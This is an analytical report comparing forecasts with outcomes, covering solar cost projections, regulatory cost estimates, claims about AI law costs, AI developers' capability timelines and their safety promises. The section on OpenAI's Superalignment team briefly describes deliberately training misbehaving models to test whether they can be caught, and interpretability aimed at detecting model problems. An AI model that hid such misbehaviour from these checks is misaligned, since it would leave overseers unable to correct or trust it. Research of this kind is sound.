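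Forecasts of solar costs were also too pessimistic. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of a solar installation would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6 percent a year, and all were below 6 percent. The cost actually fell 15 percent a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and $54 at 6 percent, but the actual cost was about $20.

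Part of the error came from limits that the modellers had imposed. Many set a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs then fell below one minimum after another. They also capped how fast countries could install panels. They imposed these limits because their models would otherwise have shown the world switching to solar implausibly fast, but every limit pushed the results towards higher costs and slower growth.

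The same forecasters weren't pessimistic about everything. Three researchers at LUT University in Finland reviewed the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 for pv magazine and found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate. Researchers who worked with a model from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research wrote in RenewEconomy that earlier models had been too optimistic about the cost of solar's rivals. climatechange.ie's *Wind and solar power are on track to exceed expectations again* names nuclear power and carbon capture as the rivals that models repeatedly overestimated. An official who found a model too pessimistic about solar would therefore have been wrong to raise its figures for small reactors too.

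Forecasters were slow to correct the error even after it became well known. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, compared the cost projections in 40 studies published from 2020 onwards with market costs. Most of the projected costs for 2050 were about the same as costs already observed. For large American solar plants, the projected construction cost in 2050 was 30 percent higher than the current cost.

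Solar projections could become too optimistic instead of too pessimistic. The IEA's *Renewable electricity* (2025) cut the forecast for renewable growth between 2025 and 2030 by 5 percent, mostly because of solar. S&P Global expected China's solar additions to drop from about 300 gigawatts in 2025 to about 200 in 2026, and the world total to fall as a result, according to Saur Energy's *Global solar additions set for first decline in 2026*. But pv magazine reports that one of the IEA's 2025 scenarios averages 540 gigawatts of new solar a year to 2035, less than the world installed in 2025.

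### Learning curves

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total quantity ever made doubles. Engineers call the relationship a learning curve, or Wright's law:

C = C₀ × (x ÷ x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the total produced so far, C is the cost at that point, and C₀ is the cost when the total was x₀. The exponent b measures how steeply costs fall. The learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls each time the total doubles, is 1 − 2^(−b). For solar modules it is about 22.5 percent, so b is about 0.37.

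Suppose modules cost $1 a watt, an invented starting price, when the world had installed 100 gigawatts. They would cost 77.5 cents at 200 gigawatts, 60 cents at 400 and 47 cents at 800. By the end of 2025 the world had installed about 2,800 gigawatts, which is 4.8 doublings, and the formula gives 29 cents.

A forecaster who knew the learning rate exactly could still have overestimated the cost by underestimating growth. If the forecaster had expected 50 gigawatts a year for thirteen years, the projected total would have been only 750 gigawatts and the projected cost 48 cents, more than 60 percent too high. In a model that uses cost to project how much solar power people buy, the high cost then lowers projected growth further.

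Another method, a general form of Moore's law, assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of production. The two methods agree when production grows at a steady rate. Way and colleagues estimated that solar generation grew 44 percent a year over thirty years, doubling every 1.9 years. At that pace, with a 22.5 percent learning rate, costs should fall by 12.5 percent a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, measured a fall of 12 percent a year in module costs since 1990.

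The methods will give different projections once growth slows, as it must, because at current rates wind and solar would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Baumgärtner and Farmer project that solar electricity will cost about $8 a megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs keep falling every year as they have, or between $12 and $15 if costs depend on production instead.

Researchers have tested these formulas by using earlier data to forecast later outcomes. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Way and colleagues' method also gives a range for each forecast. In about 6,000 trial forecasts for 50 technologies, up to twenty years ahead, the errors were about as large as predicted.

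In the one systematic comparison, experts forecast energy technology costs less accurately than Wright's and Moore's laws did. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares both kinds of forecast with actual 2019 costs for six technologies. Experts had earlier given ranges of likely future costs for each technology, and the forecasts from the two laws used only data available at that time. The laws' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and the laws' middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies.

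Both methods were still too pessimistic. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, the institute of one of the researchers, says that the middle forecasts were above the true cost for five of the six technologies. The researchers cautioned against extending the result to all technologies, since they had only six, all in energy, over ten years at most. Subsidies and other policies had sped up progress across the whole sector, so the six were hardly independent tests.

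Experts have greatly underestimated how quickly battery prices would fall. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts, which together implied that battery packs would cost around $100 a kilowatt-hour in 2050. Manufacturers reached that price in 2024.

The reliability of a learning curve depends on the cost record behind it. Way and colleagues found that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use, and nuclear power has in some cases become more expensive. Nobody could have drawn a useful curve for NuScale's reactor, because NuScale had not built any. Electrolysers have a short record, and *The structure of technological learning* reports that equally defensible ways of building a curve for them give materially different cost estimates.

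The advice has changed even for wind power, which has decades of data. In 2022 Way, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues knew of no evidence for cost floors. Four years later Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of wind farms into parts and found that turbines were getting cheaper by 4 percent a year, while the rest of the cost, such as installation and permits, was not falling. They now expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 a megawatt-hour.

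For a technology too new to have a record, experts may be more useful if they rate its design instead of forecasting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, and analysts turn those ratings into a learning rate. Researchers checked the method against the histories of onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, and its ranges overlapped with most of the actual costs. Solar panels are simple and identical, and factories make them in enormous numbers. Costs tend to fall more slowly for large plants that builders must adapt to each site, which may explain why official forecasts were too pessimistic about solar power and too optimistic about nuclear.

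This shows that an outside body with no product to sell can be wrong in the same direction for twenty years. It does not show that solar developers underestimated their own products. A regulator that replaces a developer's projection with an independent one removes the influence of the developer's motive, but the independent projection may have its own bias.

### What agencies expected rules to cost

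*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' advance cost estimates for 28 environmental and workplace rules, most of them American, with later studies of the actual costs. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of 3. By 2011 researchers had published ten surveys of such comparisons, and in every one, most of the advance estimates were too high.

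Industry estimates were probably higher still. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version of the study, describes a 1980 comparison by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett. The Environmental Protection Agency's forecasts of spending on pollution equipment ranged from 26 percent below the reported figure to 156 percent above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The comparison is rough because the consultants had data only for whole sectors.

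A rule can cost less than projected in total because it achieved less than planned. In the 1970s American steelmakers spent far less on a rule about coke ovens than the workplace safety agency had expected, but mainly because many of them did not fully comply. Each unit of protection cost more than the agency had estimated. In the 1999 sample that Harrington and colleagues studied, the two main federal agencies overestimated cost per unit for six rules and underestimated it for six. An official who halved every agency estimate, assuming that regulation always costs less than projected, would have been wrong about most of these rules.

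By contrast, the agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight rules in the sample that gave firms a financial incentive and let them choose how to respond, such as permit trading and road tolls. The researchers warned that economists like to study such rules, so the sample may contain too many of them and exaggerate the overall bias.

### Sulphur dioxide

The best-known case is a 1990 American law that required power stations to cut sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, and let them trade permits to emit it. Some industry estimates had put the cost as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits sold for $75 a ton in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999.

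Costs were lower than projected for several reasons. Engineers had expected scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gases, to catch 80 to 85 percent of it and work about 85 percent of the time, but both figures turned out to be about 95 percent. A scrubber that should have removed at most 72 percent of a plant's sulphur over a year (0.85 × 0.85) therefore removed about 90 percent, so each ton removed cost a fifth less even if the equipment cost the same. Plant operators also found that older boilers could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal, whereas analysts had assumed 5 percent. Cheaper rail transport brought more of that coal east, which would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without the law.

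But comparing $1,500 with $150 exaggerates the mistake, because a permit's price is the cost of removing one more ton and leaves out what companies have already spent on scrubbers. Harrington and colleagues concluded that the estimate of total cost for the law's first phase was about right, because companies built many scrubbers and cut emissions more than required, saving the spare permits for later. The estimate for the second phase was too high. An official who had divided every cost projection for this law by ten would have badly underestimated the cost of the first phase.

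### Why honest estimates run high

Even a firm that isn't trying to stop a rule may overstate its cost. If an agency asks what a proposal would cost, the firm's analyst can look up the price of equipment already on sale. To find a cheaper method, the firm would have to pay engineers to redesign a process. That expense is worthwhile once the rule is binding, but before then the agency may still change or abandon it.

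In the 1970s, American officials preparing a limit on a toxic chemical in beef expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers changed their practices and destroyed three. In 1986, no company had a commercial process for making the coolant that later replaced the ozone-destroying one in car air conditioners, but by the early 1990s most new American cars used the replacement.

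Industry often wins a delay by warning of ruinous costs, and when the rule finally takes effect it costs less than the warning said. Harrington and colleagues point out that the rule might have cost nearly as much as industry had warned if the agency had imposed it at once. They also cite an exception, a vehicle inspection programme that started well after its original deadline but still cost more than planned for each unit of pollution it removed, mainly because repairs cut emissions far less than the agency had expected.

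Agencies have their own reasons to estimate high. Many American laws require them to show that firms can comply, so they pick a technology that exists and calculate what it costs. Firms will buy that technology only if they find nothing cheaper, which makes the estimate close to a maximum. Agencies also often soften a rule just before issuing it without recalculating the cost.

Complaints from firms also bias cost estimates upward. Suppose an agency makes 100 estimates with honest errors, 50 too high and 50 too low. Firms persuade it to correct 30 of the low ones, and nobody challenges the high ones. The agency ends up with 50 overestimates and 20 underestimates, even though its analysts were unbiased. Railway estimates are pushed down instead, because promoters want the project and the cheapest-looking proposals win approval. This may answer Harrington and colleagues' question of why technical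 progress seems to make regulations, but not public works, cheaper than expected.

Firms sometimes gain by understating the cost of a rule. The economist Evan Kwerel showed in 1977 that firms' incentive to understate or overstate costs depends on the kind of rule. If the government charges a fee for each ton of pollution and sets the fee from the firms' cost figures, firms can lower the fee by understating their costs. If it issues a limited number of permits, they can get it to issue more by overstating their costs. A firm may also welcome a rule that hurts its competitors. The chemical company DuPont accepted the phase-out of ozone-destroying gases and owned patents on several promising substitutes.

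### Claims about the cost of AI laws

The most widely quoted industry-side estimate of the cost of the European Union's AI Act came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies. In a July 2021 report, before legislators had settled the text, Benjamin Mueller projected that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He also projected that a small business using a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, could face costs of up to €400,000.

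Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the European Commission's cost study, replied that Mueller had misread the study. It had estimated that compliance would cost about €29,000 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17 percent. The researchers said this applied only to high-risk systems whose makers had none of the required controls in place. If one system in ten is high-risk, the cost comes to 1.7 percent of all AI development spending, and less if some makers already keep records and test for errors.

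Headline totals often go wrong in this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Regulations* examined two economists' widely cited estimate that American regulation cost $843 billion in 2000. For environmental rules, the economists had taken the top of an official range of $96 billion to $170 billion, then adjusted it upwards.

Both figures for the AI Act are advance estimates, so neither can be used to disprove the other. It is too early for a study comparing them with what firms have spent. The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, and New York's will not take effect until January 2027. OpenAI's 2025 warnings about state laws included no figure that anyone could later check.

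Without an AI record, regulators therefore have to rely on the older one, which supports only a limited correction. A developer that opposes a rule has probably overstated its cost, especially if the rule leaves the method of compliance open. The American evidence gives no reason to expect an agency's own estimate of what one safety test costs to err in either direction. A large developer that supports a testing law may understate the cost, because its smaller competitors would find the tests harder to afford.

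## AI developers' capability forecasts against results

Nobody knows yet what the AI laws will cost, but some of the dates that AI developers gave for capabilities have now passed. Phrases like "smarter than any human" can describe very different systems, so the table below gives two results for each projection. The strict result is based on what an ordinary listener would have understood, and the loose result on the mildest outcome that still fits the words. The projections come from leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, and the results cover events up to early December 2026. Many of the quotations come from yearly collections of AI predictions by jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong who also grades the predictions that have come due.

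| Made | Projection | Due | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei, Anthropic: in two to three years AI could supply the missing steps for biological attacks | July 2026 | Unproven | Met in May 2025 |
| 2024 | Musk, xAI: AI "probably" smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Missed | Missed |
| January 2025 | Altman, OpenAI: the first AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Missed | Met by coding agents |
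| 2025 | Altman: AGI "probably" during this president's term | January 2029 | Pending | Pending |
| 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind: AGI probably in three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Pending | Pending |
| 2025 | Shane Legg, Google DeepMind: 50 percent chance of AGI in three years | 2028 | Pending | Pending |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Pending | Pending, arguably close |
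| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writing 90 percent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed | Reached at Anthropic, late |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Missed | Nearly, at Anthropic |
| 2025 | Musk: digital superintelligence this year, or next year "for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met, with weeks left | Not met |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | Doubtful | Met on time |
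| October 2025 | OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Pending | Pending |
| November 2025 | OpenAI: AI capable of very small discoveries in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met | Met and far exceeded, in mathematics |

Five of the thirteen forecasts are not due yet. Of the other eight, developers have met one on the strict reading and four on the loose one, so a regulator could calculate a success rate of either 13 or 50 percent from the same statements. Neither figure describes developers' forecasts in general, because people remember and collect the boldest ones.

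The pending AGI dates can't be compared with each other. Hassabis's test for AGI is whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, which is much harder than doing most office work. Legg gave a 50 percent probability, which no single outcome can prove wrong.

Amodei gave the 2023 projection to a Senate subcommittee, so it is the kind of statement regulators have to act on. In March 2025 he said Anthropic's models were approaching the level at which an unskilled person could do what had required a PhD in virology, and added, "We may actually hit that this year." Two months later, 22 months after the projection, Anthropic added stronger protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level. That gives a delay ratio of 0.6 to 0.9. But this is weaker evidence than showing that the model had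 reached that level, and Anthropic made the judgment itself.

### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei made the best-known projection in the table while answering a question about jobs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code "in three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do, how to design it and whether it was secure.

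He didn't say whose code he meant, but he was wrong if he meant everybody's. After the six months ended, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the projection. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI produced about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that went into production.

AI's share of new code has risen quickly since, although nobody measures it for the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's figure rose from 50 percent in autumn 2025 to 75 percent in April 2026. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) gives a broader measure, from the largest site for hosting code. It reports that AI agents opened over 40 percent of GitHub's pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review, in September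 2026, up from 17 percent in March.

If that share follows the S-shaped curve common among new technologies and keeps its March-to-September pace, it will reach 90 percent around October 2027. That would be about 31 months after Amodei spoke, or five times the six months he allowed. The date is rough because it rests on only two data points. The measure also misses AI-written code in pull requests that people opened themselves, so AI's true share is probably higher.

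The projection looks much more accurate if Amodei meant code written at Anthropic. By October 2025 he said that AI wrote 90 percent of the code there, which would make the delay ratio about 1.2. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) disputed this. In 2026 Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, put the share at "90%-plus", as TechSpot reported, so the company has probably reached the figure, some months late.

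Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, pressed him on what the figure meant. Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the lines of software in one sense. Amodei agreed that 90 percent of lines was "a very weak criterion" and said people had misunderstood him. He then listed harder ones:

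- AI writes all the lines.
- AI does 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos.
- AI does all of today's tasks.
- Companies need 90 percent fewer engineers.

Amodei gave his original answer in a conversation about employment, so a listener could easily have thought he meant the last of these. An official who prepared for mass unemployment among programmers in 2025 would have acted on a projection that Amodei says he never made.

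### The research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had its research intern, by which it meant a system that does tasks of up to a few days under human direction. OpenAI's staff clearly value AI agents. By mid-August they were running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Asked to make a hypothetical choice in a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its people, to keep the best coding agents. But in the six months before the announcement, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful ones needed someone to step in at least once.

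EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the success rates OpenAI published in November for tasks that agents finished without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not come entirely from better models. The rates in the September report also came from an AI classifier and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If most of those tasks failed, the true rates were lower.

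These figures cover tasks of up to one working day, but the definition of an intern includes tasks of a few days. Doubling the task length from about three hours to about six cut the odds of success by a bit over a third. If every further doubling did the same, an agent would finish a three-day task unaided about 18 percent of the time. So OpenAI had not reached its goal by October if an intern must complete a few days' work unaided, but it had if people can direct and correct the agent, as they do human interns.

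Success rates also varied greatly by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single date for "an AI researcher" covers all of these jobs, and the system won't be able to replace a person until it can do every one of them.

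OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028, which according to Fortune would be able to set its own research questions. In September 2026 people still set OpenAI's research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. The intern's success is therefore little evidence of whether the automated researcher will be on time, because the intern did hardly any of the work that will be hardest for the automated researcher.

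### Dates that keep moving

Musk has made roughly the same forecast for three years. In 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he expected it that year or the next. At Davos in January 2026 he said it might come by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. His dates for Tesla's robotaxis slipped in much the same way. Multiplying his estimates by a fixed factor helps little, because an official who tripled each predicted wait would have got a later date with every new forecast.

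Anthropic's date for powerful AI has moved less, but Amodei gave a later one at the Council on Foreign Relations, four days after the company's submission to the White House. He said models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, able to do anything a person can do on a computer, would take "another two years, three years, maybe four". His range of March 2027 to March 2029 started about where the company's ended. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent" and said people might spend the next ten years laughing at him.

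The submission used neither the longer range nor the percentage. An agency that had read both would have planned for a range of arrival dates spanning more than two years, and for perhaps a one-in-four chance that the systems would not have arrived by the end of that period.

Whether the prediction with the earlier date proves correct will depend partly on its wording. One commenter on jessicata's list noted that Anthropic had described a system that could match Nobel Prize winners at tasks lasting hours, days or perhaps weeks, and had not promised Nobel-level discoveries, which take years. Read strictly, the prediction requires a system to do this in most disciplines and also operate laboratory equipment. By December 2026 AI systems had some of these abilities, and the forecast period had a few months left.

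### Outside forecasters

Forecasters with nothing to sell have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament on future risks. The participants included superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and specialists in AI and other fields. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. The tournament also covered three common tests of AI ability. The superforecasters gave probabilities of 7, 9 and 20 percent to the scores that AI reached by mid-2025, and the specialists gave between 21 and 44 percent.

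These four outcomes all depended on how fast AI improved in general, so the errors in forecasting them are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The specialists made a smaller mistake, which suggests that knowing the field helped.

Later forecasters, who had seen ChatGPT, instead overestimated progress on some tests. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 percent, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, graded their own work. Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81 percent.

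Overall, they found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. These paces correspond to delay ratios of about 1.5 and 1.3. Both are far below the ratios of about 3 that were common in the other industries, even though the scenario was among the most aggressive of its time.

In November 2026 the same group decided that its forecasts had been too slow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, were responding to an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. From this the forecasters calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive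 model had given a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

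The table tracks Kokotajlo's forecast dates over the year. The dates are for different milestones, of which the automated coder should arrive first. An automated coder is a system a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its software engineers.

| When he gave it | Milestone | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
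| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. On 30 September, Kokotajlo gave the Senate his estimate of about 50 percent by the end of 2028, which was out of date within six weeks.

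The new date is also uncertain. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not determine why their model had been wrong. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up factor between 1.3 and 3. If 1.3 is right and AI still accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up, AI has sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, which is much less surprising. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several other prominent people who moved their forecasts earlier in November, along with many sceptics. Since the people who revised were reacting to the same METR report, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

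METR's own tests may not settle the matter soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the skills AI uses in AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### What the scorecards leave out

Collections of graded predictions seem to be an easy source for a reference class. Of the eleven predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, one was correct, one was partly correct and nine were wrong, eight of them because they expected too much. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, who predicted that no system would do more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025.

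But jessicata calls the list a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. People who expect an ordinary year rarely announce it. The list also mixes company leaders with anonymous enthusiasts, one of whom said an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs in six months. An official who used 8 in 11 as the rate at which developers overpromise would therefore be misled by how the predictions were selected.

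The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review by the investment firm Air Street Capital, has a better record. Its writers make about ten predictions a year and grade them in the next edition. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partly right ones. They scored 75 percent on products and companies' behaviour, but only 38 percent on investment and 38 percent on geopolitics.

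The State of AI Report deliberately forecasts unlikely events, so half of them coming true is more impressive than a coin toss. Its writers grade their own forecasts, and say that readers should be suspicious of the partial scores. The report's *The Calls We Got Right* collects the best forecasts, including one about opposition to data centres that the writers had graded as only partly right. Most misses were a matter of timing. For example, one forecast was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. The writers marked it wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

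### Skills arrive before their effects

In the main table, developers' forecasts were most accurate about what their systems could do and least accurate about the effects on the wider economy. Altman made both kinds of forecast in a January 2025 post, writing that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The first part came true for programming. By September 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged, however, that general-purpose assistants had struggled to find wide use.

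The second part has held up worse. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had them with those that didn't yet. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to firms' software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

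Amodei's explanation is that the models' ability and their spread through the economy are both growing quickly, but the spread lags behind. He told Patel that a large company has to get approval from its lawyers, change security permissions and rewrite old software before it can use a tool that a start-up adopts at once. Patel suspected that this was an excuse for what the models couldn't do. He argued that an AI can read a company's files in minutes and never needs hiring interviews, so if it were as good as a person, companies should find it easier to take on than a new employee.

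Chen and Stratton's results partly support each side. Firms adopted the tools and their output still lagged, so slow adoption can't fully explain the lag. Some of it came from how firms organise work, since people still had to check everything. But if more of the changes needed revision, some of it also came from the quality of the code, which is a limit of the models.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Scores on some tests, such as SWE-bench, rose more slowly than forecasters expected. One enthusiast predicted a score of 75 percent by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many subjects, but the best score by then was about 37 percent. Revenue, which is an economic effect, exceeded forecasts. OpenAI's reached an annual rate of about $20 billion in 2025, while *AI 2027* had forecast $18 billion, and the survey forecasters had underestimated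 the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. So it may be more accurate to say that developers' forecasts are most reliable for what developers can bring about themselves, and least reliable for changes that other people and firms have to make.

### Better informed, or selling

Developers may know more than outsiders because they see unreleased models and watch their own staff use them. Two months before the period Amodei gave in his biological warning began, Anthropic could no longer rule out that one of its models was as dangerous as he had warned. On a reasonable reading, OpenAI's intern arrived in the promised month, and outside forecasters moved their dates earlier for most of 2026. OpenAI also published the 25 percent success rate on serving code, which a company trying only to impress would not choose to show.

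Each of those successes also depends on the company's own definition or its own tests. Musk, whose company was repeatedly raising money, gave a 2024 date that was too early and a 2025 date that has only weeks left to come true.

Anthropic's forecasts from March 2025 allow a small test of whether developers shorten their dates to suit the audience. If they do, they should give the shortest dates to whoever can help them most. Anthropic gave the shorter range to the White House, which it was asking for power lines and export controls. Amodei gave a think tank audience the longer range, with a probability attached. This is a single pair of statements, and a policy team may have written the first while Amodei improvised the second, but the difference is consistent with developers shortening their dates to suit the audience.

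Amodei's projection about code could have come from an honest expert or a salesman. His date was off by months for Anthropic, where he could see what was happening, and by years for everyone else, about whom he knew less. The error about everyone else made the company's main product look more important than it was.

Asking outsiders does not fully avoid the problem, because their latest dates depend on the developers. METR's estimate was about Anthropic, and another method in the update by Lifland and colleagues extends a graph that Anthropic published. Lifland and colleagues' date for an AI that can replace researchers is now earlier than OpenAI's target of March 2028, so an agency that pushed OpenAI's date later to correct for salesmanship would move further from the outside forecast.

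## AI developers' safety promises and deadlines against results

Developers also promise safeguards against what their systems can do, but the record for those promises is much shorter than the one for capabilities. It consists of two research goals, one deadline that many companies accepted together, seven dated goals that Anthropic set for itself in 2026, and a handful of conditional commitments. Most of these come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies did much of the assessment themselves. The record is too small for officials to calculate a delay ratio and apply it to the next safety timeline, but it shows that different kinds of promise fail in different ways.

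A research goal is a discovery that a company hopes to make by a certain year. A dated commitment is a company's promise to do something within its control by a certain day, such as publishing a document. A conditional commitment has no date, because the company promises to act only if a model reaches a stated level of ability.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control such a system and said one could arrive within the decade. The team planned to first build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining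 work. The team would test its methods by deliberately training misbehaving models and checking whether it could catch them.

OpenAI said it might not succeed, so the four years were a target. But it also promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, which an outsider could in principle measure. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about six people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to that share, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, less than a year into the four, after both its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

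Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the final year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team. The promised share would also have shrunk as OpenAI's computing power grew, because the promise covered only what the company had in July 2023. If the total had doubled every year, permanently reserving that fifth would have given the team 10 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent by the deadline.

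The outcome of OpenAI's alignment goal won't be settled until July 2027, and the company has continued to do alignment research. But its own later dates make success on schedule unlikely. The plan needed an automated alignment researcher well before July 2027, and OpenAI now aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unless alignment is easier to automate than other AI research, the tool will arrive after the deadline for the work it was meant to do.

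### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model, instead of judging it only by what it does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also forecast that it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), and said he would "bet strongly" on this.

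If these dates and his date of 2026 or 2027 for powerful AI were all correct, the full diagnostic tool would arrive three to nine years after the systems that most needed it. He hoped that limits on chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use some of that time for interpretability. That lead would help with the 2027 goal but would not close the gap of three to nine years.

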